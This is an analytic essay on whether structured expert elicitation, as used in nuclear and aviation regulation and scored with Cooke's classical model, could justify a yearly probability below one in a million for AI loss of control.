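# Structured expert elicitation as evidence for very low AI catastrophe probabilities

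## The one-in-a-million target and what expert elicitation is

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from selected experts. It involves training, shared evidence, review and a stated rule for combining the answers. Nuclear regulators have used it for decades to estimate the probabilities of accidents too rare to count, and some of those estimates are very small. Could a panel of experts using this procedure justify the claim that the yearly probability of AI loss of control is below one in a million? Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. It has never happened, so its frequency can't be measured, and expert judgement is one of the few possible sources of an estimate.

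### The vocabulary of elicitation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts expert judgement as elicitation only when it is produced through a formal, structured process. An engineer's guess over the telephone does not qualify, but the process would if six engineers read the same file of valve tests, wrote down estimates, challenged one another's reasoning and then revised their estimates. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) cautions that elicitation does not necessarily create knowledge, and that experts can only evaluate and combine the knowledge that exists.

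A panel can estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself (a bottom-line estimate) or of one event that could contribute to it, such as a valve staying open when it should close (a component estimate). An analyst then feeds the component estimates into a larger risk model. Much of the NRC's own use of elicitation has been for components, such as human error rates and the frequency of pipe breaks in a reactor's cooling circuit.

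Each expert supplies a subjective probability, a measure of degree of belief under imperfect knowledge. If an inspector gives a 2% chance that a particular weld will crack this year, that figure reflects how strongly she expects a crack, given the X-rays, the age of the steel and the fate of similar welds. It isn't a frequency taken from a long series of identical welds. She also has to judge which welds count as similar, and that kind of judgement gets harder as events become more unusual. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a spectrum from coin tosses, where past tosses are a highly reliable guide, through car accidents, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, to geopolitical events, where the choice of comparison is fuzzier still.

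Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30%, for example, if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. US weather forecasters do well on this test, while doctors diagnosing pneumonia have done very badly. Analysts can similarly score a panel of experts using seed questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not.

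Often the unknown is a quantity, and the expert gives quantiles, which are values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. A valve specialist might give 3 leaks next year as her 5% quantile and 40 as her 95% quantile, meaning she sees a 5% chance of fewer than 3 leaks and a 5% chance of more than 40. If she is well calibrated, then over many such questions the truth will fall below her 5% quantile about 5% of the time.

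Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance variation in the world. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll involves chance, but you are also uncertain because you don't know what is on the other three faces. You could defend 1/3 as the probability of a star, since one of the three faces you have seen has one. You could also say 1/6, the share of faces you know have stars, or 4/6, the share that could have them.

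Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk and that a single probability hides how much of it there is. One expert who answers 25% may assign a weight of 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against it. Another may assign 0.001 to the evidence for, 0.003 to the evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance. Both answer 25% because the ratio of for to against is the same, but a policymaker would want to know which of them was answering.

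### Where the numerical targets come from

The one-in-a-million figure has a long history in nuclear regulation, which Hossein Nourbakhsh traces in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 1973 the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that serious accidents should have a frequency below one in a million per reactor per year (10^-6 per reactor-year). By "serious" they meant radiation doses above the limits in the reactor siting rules. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews reactor safety for the NRC, proposed the same number for a different event, an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

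A looser figure, 10^-4 per reactor-year, covers damage inside the reactor. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980 as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. It thought a much lower melt frequency would be hard to demonstrate with very high confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can make several things fail at once. So it set a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radioactivity. The Commission adopted the 10^-4 figure as a trial design objective for core melt in 1983, left it out of the final policy in 1986, and in 1990 endorsed it for core damage as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

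In its 1986 policy, the Commission proposed, for its staff to examine further, that the mean frequency of a large release to the environment should be below 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation. The advisory committee had recommended much the same that April, but neither had defined "large". The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any definition they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the Commission's own public health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. For operating reactors, the staff preferred a pair of measures, and the advisory committee endorsed values for them: core damage no more often than 10^-4 per reactor-year, and a chance of containment failure, given core damage, of no more than one in ten. Multiplied together, these allow core damage with containment failure at a frequency of 10^-5 per reactor-year,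 which is ten times looser than the guideline.

Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour. In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the probability of any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to 10^-9 per flight hour, or one in a billion. A later FAA circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that probability, or one in a billion per flight hour.

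Dividing a risk allowance among hazards makes each limit look stricter without making anyone safer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives another example, from rocket launches. US regulators used to limit each of three launch hazards to 30 in a million, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the earlier total of 90 in a million.

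One in a million per year is also a common limit on the risk that any one person dies from an activity. Koessler and colleagues list British, international nuclear and maritime bodies among those that use it, and suggest that regulators have largely copied one another. Regulators agree far less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 10^-6 per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, down to 10^-11 per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. If human extinction had a probability of 10^-6 per year, each person's risk from it would be within the usual individual limit, but with eight billion people alive the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. A regulator as strict as Switzerland about large accidents would want a much lower probability.

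For AI, Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should begin to define risk thresholds and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set them, but they propose no figure. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by a model's capabilities instead of by probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce estimates that could be compared with a threshold, but leaves the threshold to others. The target of one in a million per year for loss of control is therefore borrowed from other fields, and its closest precedents are the nuclear guideline and the individual-risk limit.

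### Years, centuries, models and hours

A probability of this kind means little without its unit. To convert a yearly probability p into a probability P over T years, assume that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^T, so

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

When p × T is small, the probability P over T years is almost exactly p × T, so a yearly probability of 10^-6 becomes about 1 in 10,000 over a century. The reverse conversion, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), turns 1% per century into about 1 in 10,000 per year. An expert's estimate of 1% for the century is therefore about a hundred times the one-in-a-million target. Simply dividing by the number of years is less accurate for larger probabilities. For example, 50% per century is 0.69% per year, not 0.5%.

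Here is what "one in a million" means under four different units. The number of models and the running time are illustrative assumptions.

| One in a million per... | Assumed exposure | Chance in a year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | none needed | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| century | none needed | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| model | 20 new models a year | about 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 500 |
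| deployment hour | one system running all year | about 1 in 115 | about 58% |

If a thousand systems ran all year, a one-in-a-million chance per hour would make the event almost certain. That calculation treats each hour of each copy as an independent trial, which is doubtful because copies of one model share the same flaws and may fail together or not at all.

The aviation limit shows how misleading a number can be without its unit. Murray and colleagues convert one failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 aircraft-years by dividing a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes that the aircraft flies continuously. At a more ordinary 3,000 flight hours a year, the limit is about one in 333,000 aircraft-years. Either way, the limit on one failure condition in one aircraft is several times looser than 10^-6 per year, although it looks a thousand times stricter. Across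 all 100 conditions and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, about three fatal accidents a year would be consistent with the objective. Similarly, a hundred reactors that each just meet 10^-6 per reactor-year have a joint risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year.

The one-in-a-million target for loss of control applies to the whole world, so all developers and models share it. If 20 models split it equally, each would be allowed a probability of 1 in 20 million.

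Koessler and colleagues suggest a period of 12 months for AI because it fits the business cycle, but they note that a project to build a biological weapon can take several years, so its harm might fall outside that period. The assumption of constant risk is another weakness. If a 1% risk for the century were concentrated in a single decade, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000 in that decade, ten times the average, and close to zero in the other ninety years. A forecaster who expects AI to pass through a dangerous transition believes the risk is distributed roughly like this, so dividing their estimate for the century by a hundred would misstate their view.

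### Which catastrophe

Studies of AI risk also cover different events, and four are easy to confuse: loss of control, human extinction, the death of 10% of humanity, and a large financial loss.

Two of the four are nested. Extinction includes the death of 10% of humanity, so it can't be the more probable of the two over the same period. Showing that the 10% event is below one in a million therefore shows the same for extinction, but showing it for extinction doesn't show it for the 10% event. Loss of control is different because it is defined by who is in charge, not by how many people die. People could lose control of AI systems and survive, or terrorists could kill hundreds of millions with a pathogen that an obedient AI system helped them design. Someone who puts loss of control at 1 in 1,000 per year, and thinks one case in a thousand would end in extinction, can consistently put extinction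 by this route at one in a million per year, even though their estimate for loss of control is a thousand times the target.

Measures of financial loss are even less like the one-in-a-million target. Murray and colleagues express cyber risk as the probability that a year's damage exceeds a given number of dollars, which suits a harm that happens every year in some amount. Where AI adds to an existing risk, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase that AI causes. A new risk such as rogue AI has no earlier level to subtract, so the limit applies to the whole risk.

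The word "catastrophic" can refer to very different events. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a severity scale whose top level begins at a million deaths, an existential threat to humanity, or $100 billion in losses. The experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a market crash that killed no one could be rated the same as extinction. The death of 10% of humanity would also be 800 times the million-death threshold. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" over the next five years. Comparing their answers with a forecast of extinction by 2100 requires converting both the period and the event.

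Even careful writers sometimes use different terms for the same estimate. Lohn reports an estimate of 0.25 from a group of people worried about AI, once as the probability of existential catastrophe and once as the probability of extinction by 2100. Lohn also suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the disagreement among experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought sceptical and worried forecasters together. The two groups disagreed less when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, such as a large fall in human well-being.

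## What nuclear regulators' elicitation guidance requires

The NRC's procedures for elicitation grew out of work on burying radioactive waste and protecting reactors from earthquakes. In 1996 the agency published guidance (NUREG-1563) on how the builders of a waste repository could use expert judgement to show that they met its rules. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, quote some of the guidance's conditions for using experts: nobody can reasonably obtain the data, the uncertainties are large and matter to whether the repository complies, and more than one conceptual model fits the evidence.

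The earthquake guidance came a year later. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had produced different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The NRC and two co-sponsors asked a seven-member group, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how to do such studies. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), concluded that differences between studies came from procedure rather than technical matters. The two teams had questioned their experts and combined the answers in different ways. That is a good reason to standardise the procedure, but it also means an elicited number depends partly on how the organisers asked for it. Even if two panels follow the same procedure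 and agree, both can be wrong.

The NRC revised the earthquake guidance in 2012 and again in 2018, when it published *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. By then it had plenty of experience to draw on, partly because US plant owners had used the SSHAC process to reassess their sites after the Fukushima disaster. The 2024 guidance (NUREG-2255) adapts the process to subjects that have no elicitation rules of their own. NRC staff tested drafts in three pilot projects, on fire-damaged electrical cables, errors by reactor crews and leaking valves.

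### When to use elicitation

The 2024 guidance sets three conditions for using expert elicitation. There must be a decision to make or a model to build, the existing information must be sparse or uncertain, and the benefit must justify the cost and delay. Even then, the NRC warns against elicitation if analysis could deal with the uncertainty better, or if there are too few experts to represent the field. It also rules out choosing elicitation only to save money, since doing it properly takes a lot of time and resources.

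Above all, the NRC says that "elicitation is not a substitute for data" and prefers data collection where it is possible. The volcano studies for the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada are an example. Hanks and colleagues recount that ten experts, chosen from 70 candidates, finished a first assessment in 1996 using 15 years of geological and volcanic data. A later magnetic survey suggested that unknown volcanic centres might lie buried nearby. The Department of Energy and the NRC agreed to gather more data, and the second study paused for a year while crews drilled. Its eight experts then made new assessments instead of adjusting the old ones.

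### Seven principles and ten steps

The NRC requires every elicitation, whatever its size, to follow seven principles. The panel must represent the wider technical community and examine a representative range of data and models. Its members take responsibility for the results and give their own views, not those of their employers or the sponsor. They should be free of conflicts of interest as far as practical, and must disclose any that remain. They must also interact, because collecting separate opinions isn't enough. The process must be structured, and the record must let users see the inputs, the reasoning and the limitations.

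Ten steps put these principles into practice.

| Step | What happens | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the elicitation | The team states the problem, the assumptions and the intended use, and splits the problem into narrow questions | A good answer to the wrong question |
| 2. Form the panel | The team picks experts, integrators and reviewers | A narrow or compromised sample of the field |
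| 3. Plan the project | The team sets out tasks, workshops, budget and checkpoints | Running out of time or money |
| 4. Assemble the dataset | Every expert gets the same data and models | Reliance on whatever each expert happens to know |
| 5. Refine the questions | Experts probe the wording and the assumptions | Two experts reading one question differently |
| 6. Train and pilot | Experts practise giving probabilities and rehearse the procedure | Biased or meaningless numbers |
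| 7. Elicit judgements | One workshop examines the evidence and another takes estimates | Premature opinions and domination by forceful colleagues |
| 8. Integrate | Integrators combine the estimates and defend the result at a third workshop | An average that hides serious dissent |
| 9. Document | The team records the data, the reasoning and each expert's input | A number that outsiders can't trace |
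| 10. Review throughout | Independent reviewers follow the project from start to finish | Errors that surface only at the end |

The pilot projects show that even specialists can easily misunderstand questions about familiar machinery. In the valve project, the experts and the sponsor understood "common cause failure", a standard term in reactor risk analysis, in several different ways. Nobody noticed until the group workshop, after training and individual interviews. In the project on crew errors, one expert misread the question despite repeated explanations, and the lead integrator left out that expert's estimates. "Loss of control" is a much less settled term than those used in either project.

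Experts had particular trouble with very small probabilities. The valve experts had to estimate failure rates of about 10^-8 per hour or lower, but their training exercises had used far larger probabilities. A facilitator tried to help with a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes. In the crew-error project, where the probabilities were typically below 1 in 1,000, one expert admitted writing down numbers with "no idea what they actually meant". Some left blanks where they expected a very low probability. After extra training, the experts explained their thinking better and gave more consistent estimates, though this doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

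A more basic difficulty in the cable project was that some panel members said at first that they had no basis for putting numbers on cases without test data. The panel grouped or excluded cases to avoid estimating some of them. The project's reviewers treated this as reluctance that better training should address, and noted that the experts did have opinions about the physics and the expected trends. That seems fair for cables, since engineers can reason from one type of burnt cable to another. For an event unlike anything that has been tested, "I have no basis" may be the most accurate answer, and training experts not to give it will tend to produce numbers even from those who have no knowledge to base them on.

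The NRC's documents also contain conflicting advice on how to counter bias. In 2018 the NRC wrote that the most effective method is to make experts aware of their biases and encourage them to resist. A 2024 NRC document reported that awareness seems to have little effect, citing published studies and first-hand observation. The 2024 document relies more on the structure of the process. For example, experts give their highest and lowest plausible values before their best estimate, so that they don't fix on a central figure and adjust too little. They also take turns presenting, and the group sits quietly for two or three minutes after each presentation before responding.

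### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The SSHAC process separates arguing for a theory from judging it. A proponent expert advocates a model, usually their own. An evaluator has to set aside any favourite and weigh all the models on their merits. An integrator combines those evaluations into a single probability distribution. Resource experts supply data without taking a side. Hanks and colleagues remark that scientists who made their names by proving others wrong do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

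In its 2024 guidance, the NRC divides the work a little differently. Proponent experts evaluate the evidence and give the estimates themselves, then defend them against challenge, while technical integrators combine the results. The NRC suggests four to six proponents because workshops in the pilots became hard to manage with more than six or seven.

There are four levels of SSHAC study:

- **Level 1:** an integrator, either one analyst or a small team, reviews the literature and builds the distribution.
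- **Level 2:** the integrators also contact outside experts, to learn about their data and the reasons behind rival views.
- **Level 3:** proponents and resource experts debate the evidence in at least three workshops, and one team of integrators then evaluates everything.
- **Level 4:** several evaluators or teams each build their own distribution, and a facilitator combines them.

Cost and effort increase most between Level 2 and Level 3. The extra money buys "regulatory assurance", which the NRC defines as confidence that the study has properly considered the data, models and methods of the wider field and represented the defensible interpretations. Regulatory assurance does not measure how close the answer is to the truth, and even a fully compliant study may not be accepted.

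Peer review is "participatory" because the reviewers attend the workshops and comment while the team can still change its work. They check whether the team has considered the relevant data and models, justified its choices and followed the process, but they don't make estimates themselves. At the end of a SSHAC study, they give their verdict in a letter to the sponsor. Their review protects against carelessness and one-sidedness, but they can't check the estimates against the true answer because they don't know it either.

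### What "center, body, and range" means

The aim of the elicitation is to represent the "center, body, and range" of a technical community's views. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the limits of what the experts consider credible. The experts do not have to reach consensus. If most specialists think a valve will leak about once in 1,000 years, but a few have good reasons for once in 100, the result should show both estimates.

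In 1997, SSHAC aimed to represent the views that the wider field would hold if all its members had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. Hanks and colleagues call this a hypothetical construct. They note that the only way to check the result would be to repeat the whole process with different experts, which nobody had done as of 2009. They still believed, from experience, that the larger studies represented their fields well.

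The NRC later changed the wording to the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". In its 2018 guidelines, the NRC kept that aim and said that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the center, body and range, because the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence has to come from the process and the reviewers' endorsement. The NRC took the same position in 2024, saying that a good judgement is accurate, precise and complete, but that nobody can demonstrate those qualities analytically when the truth is unknown.

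Expert elicitation can only capture what a community knows, including how far its members disagree. A view held by 90% of a panel doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. Seismologists base their opinions on records of many earthquakes, so a faithful summary of those opinions is very useful. If the experts in a field know little, even a faithful summary of their opinions would mostly record their ignorance.

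The NRC tells integrators to remove interpretations they find indefensible, and not to keep them at a low weight just to look inclusive. This is sensible for most engineering questions, but when probabilities are very small, the decision to remove an interpretation can determine whether a panel meets its target. Suppose a panel on AI risk is 99% confident in an account on which loss of control is practically impossible, and gives 1% to an account on which its probability is 1 in 1,000 per year. The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the one-in-a-million target. If the integrators remove the minority account as indefensible, the panel meets the target easily. There is no test of whether they judged its credibility correctly.

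### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Studies of AI risk have tended to use lighter methods than these. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they revise their own. The NRC describes the rounds as continuing until the experts reach a consensus, but many studies stop after a fixed number. The experts usually don't know who gave which answer, so they have less reason to defer to a famous colleague.

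The IDEA protocol is named for its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research a question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers, without names, and discuss why the answers differ. Each gives a second private estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the others, and an analyst combines the estimates mathematically, often with a simple average.

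Its standard question has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. Someone estimating next year's valve leaks at a plant might answer 4, 30, 12 and 80%. The analyst can then widen or narrow everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence before combining them. Users often drop the fourth part when eliciting the probability of a single event, because whether or not the event happens, the outcome can't show whether the "true" probability was inside the range.

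| Method | Typical time | Interaction | Shared evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Weeks to months | Written feedback between rounds | Optional, often a short briefing | None built in |
| IDEA | Days to weeks | One discussion between two private estimates | Background notes and whatever the experts contribute | None built in |
| NRC 2024 procedure | Months at least | Usually two or three workshops, with challenge and defence | Full dataset, ideally a month before the first workshop | Independent reviewers throughout |
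| SSHAC Level 3 or 4 | About two to four years | At least three workshops, plus working meetings | Purpose-built database, sometimes with new fieldwork | Independent reviewers throughout, with a closing letter |

Lighter methods such as Delphi and IDEA are cheap enough to repeat when the evidence changes, and they can include many more people than a workshop can. But they mostly lack the part of the nuclear process that exposes weak reasoning, in which experts who have studied the same evidence must defend their estimates aloud in front of outside reviewers. The NRC also wants experts' judgements to be attributed by name, while Delphi and IDEA usually hide who said what from the other participants. The NRC bases the level of effort on the safety significance of the question, the variety of expertise involved and the amount of dispute in the field. AI loss of control would rank near the top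 on all three, so by this standard a claim of one in a million would need something like a Level 3 or 4 study.

### Would AI loss of control qualify?

AI loss of control easily meets the conditions for needing expert elicitation, because decisions depend on it, direct data don't exist and the uncertainty is large. A panel would also need a technical community to represent, a dataset to share and competing models to evaluate, and these conditions are harder to meet.

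**A defined technical community.** Earthquake specialists are few and easy to identify. Hanks and colleagues estimate that several dozen people in the United States are well versed in predicting ground motion, and that only five or six are acknowledged leaders. Loss of control only partly meets this precondition. A panel could draw on engineers who train AI models, researchers who test them for deception, computer security specialists, forecasters and philosophers, but these groups have no shared training and no agreed way to decide who is an expert on the question. An organiser could still assemble a panel, but it would be hard to say whose center, body and range it represented.

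A team could compile a shared dataset of safety test results, incident reports and experiments in which researchers try to defeat safeguards. Developers hold much of this material privately, but the valve project faced a similar obstacle. Important design information reached its experts only about a week before their interviews, partly because the plant had to approve its release. A more serious problem is that the data describe lesser failures of existing systems, while the question is about a catastrophe that may involve future systems.

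Seismologists can also use evidence from much further back. When analysts extended the Yucca Mountain earthquake study to probabilities of 10^-8 per year, they got extremely large ground motions. Researchers responded by studying both the physical limits on shaking and fragile rock formations that strong shaking would have toppled. A formation that has stood for thousands of years is evidence that no such shaking occurred there in that time. Advanced AI systems have existed for only a few years, and nothing similar constrains estimates of their behaviour.

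The data would also go out of date quickly. The NRC calls a hazard study a snapshot in time, and expects the larger studies to remain stable for a reasonable period. A project to replace a 1986 earthquake model began in 2008. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, so a study lasting two to four years would probably finish after the systems it examined were no longer in use.

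**Competing models.** This is the weakest of the three. Rival earthquake models answer the same numerical question, such as how strongly the ground will shake 10 km from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, and evaluators can compare the answers with recordings. Even so, the experts in a large Swiss study weighted the ground-motion models by scientific merit, and Hanks and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are more subjective than probability distributions for specific quantities. Rival accounts of AI loss of control differ over whether training could produce systems with harmful goals and whether people would notice in time. Most are arguments that don't yield a yearly frequency, and there is no past loss of control to compare them with. An evaluator could judge how persuasive each is, but would have to come up with the frequency themselves. Narrower questions come closer to qualifying. For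 example, people who test whether a particular monitoring system catches a particular kind of sabotage have results to share and rival methods to compare.

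## Tests of how accurate experts are at small probabilities

The NRC relies on process and peer review because it can't check a panel's answer against the truth. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed a partial remedy in which analysts score experts on seed questions, whose answers are already known, and give more weight to those who do well. His method, the classical model, has produced much of the evidence on how well technical experts judge their own uncertainty. Nearly all of that evidence concerns 5% and 95% quantiles, which are far from probabilities like one in a million.

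### How the classical model scores experts

Experts in a classical-model study answer two sets of questions in the same format, usually by giving a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for each question. The target questions are the ones the study exists to answer. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst already knows the answers or sometimes learns them only after the elicitation. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. For the seed questions, nine experts estimated figures for 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially, before US agencies published them. The target questions included what those figures would have been if ocean-going ships had never brought foreign species into the lakes.

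The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the truths will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how far her record departs from that pattern. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula. With M seed questions, s for the share of truths that fell in a bin and p for the share that should have, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bins and multiplies the total by 2M:

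statistic = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p).

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Three of the true values fall below her 5% quantile, two fall in each middle bin, and three fall above her 95% quantile.

| Where the truth fell | Expected share (p) | Truths out of ten | Actual share (s) | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
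| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |

The last column adds up to about 0.75, and multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of 15.0. If the expert's quantiles were right, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by chance. Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic of 15.0 or more, which is about 0.002, or twice in a thousand tries.

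Small differences between scores mean little. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because ten true values can't be divided exactly into shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who give the same 5% and 95% quantiles and differ only in four of their medians. Both are well calibrated, but one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. The test is also weak at detecting ranges that are too wide. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, with five above her medians and five below, would score about 0.55, even if her ranges were wide enough to contain 999 true values in 1,000.

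A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst finds the span that covers every expert's quantiles (and the true answer, for a seed question) and extends it by 10% at each end. The score is Σ f ln(f/r), where f is the probability the expert puts in each bin and r is the fraction of the span that the bin covers. For a percentage that could lie from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst then averages each expert's scores over all the questions.

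An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and it is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration affects the weight far more than information does, because information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more. If the expert in the worked example had an information score of 1.1, the product of her two scores would be about 0.002. A colleague with a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55 would have a product of 0.46 and therefore more than 200 times her weight.

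The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights, and usually sets the cut-off where the combination scores best. This often excludes most of the panel. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, one expert got all the weight. In the Great Lakes study, the experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. An equal-weight combination scored 0.044, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The performance-weighted combination used two of the nine experts and scored 0.93, but it was scored on the same 13 questions used to select them.

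### How often experts miss

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. When psychologists ask for ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the ranges typically contain it about half the time. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes this bias as pervasive and cites a 1982 paper by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked for ranges that should have missed the truth only 2% of the time. The ranges missed it more than 40% of the time. Feedback cut the miss rate roughly in half, to about ten times what it should have been.

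In these experiments, the error was proportionally larger for the smaller probability. Outcomes that people had given a 10% chance happened about five times too often, and those given a 2% chance happened about twenty times too often. Two figures from different experiments can't establish a trend, much less one that extends to one in a million, but they suggest that an expert could be moderately overconfident about ordinary ranges and much more so about extremes.

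Specialists' central estimates are closer to the truth than novices' are, but specialists also give narrower ranges, so their ranges can miss the truth as often as novices' do. Physicists have also made their error bars too narrow. In 1917 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was about 0.6% too low, roughly six times the error he had allowed for, because he used too low a figure for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same figure could not have exposed the mistake. Later measurements of other constants, including the speed of light, have also fallen outside earlier error bars more often than they should have.

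The classical-model studies test professionals on questions from their own fields, such as volcanoes, air quality, disease and airport safety. A well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of having three or more of ten true values fall outside her 90% ranges, so three misses may be bad luck. The chance of five or more is 0.2%, so luck is a poor explanation for five misses. Most experts do badly on the full calibration test. In the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 87 experts scored above 0.05 and 233 scored below. About a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom failed at the 5% level.

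How many experts pass depends on how much weight the test gives to the tails. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) applied five tests to 6,864 answers from the same 49 studies. Far too many true values fell in the tails. With the classical model's usual way of drawing a curve through an expert's quantiles, 27% of experts passed the chi-square test, and about 60% passed two tests that are relatively insensitive to the tails. On the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails extra weight, 46% of experts passed with the usual curve and only 17% with a smoother one. The experts' answers were identical in both cases, so the result depended heavily on the analysts' assumptions about the tails.

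### Performance weights against equal weights

If most experts are poorly calibrated, a panel might do better by relying on the few who are not. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies, but this was on the same questions used to set the weights. A fair comparison needs new questions. The answers to target questions rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions, calculate weights from the rest and score the result on those they held back.

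The first tests held back one question at a time, and their results were mixed. Robert Clemen, an early critic, found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for it across 28 studies, then no significant difference across a larger set of 40.

Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. In his coin-toss example, one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts have equal weight and their average is 50%. If the analyst holds back one tail, the remaining tosses include one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The weighted average for heads rises to 68%, which leaves a 32% chance for the missing tail. Whichever toss the analyst removes, the weights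 shift towards the expert who gave it the lower probability. Cooke's arithmetic is right, and this bias is a good reason to hold back several questions at once.

Colson and Cooke set experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues repeated the test on a larger collection and found the same result in 42 of 49 studies.

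Performance weighting did better overall because it gave narrower ranges. Its calibration was modestly worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-back questions in the larger collection, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues point out that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. They also found that the medians of performance-weighted combinations were much closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' medians. Someone planning for sea-level rise would probably accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for these benefits. But a regulator assessing a claim of very low risk needs to know how likely the truth is to lie above the panel's upper limit, and a narrower range doesn't make that less likely.

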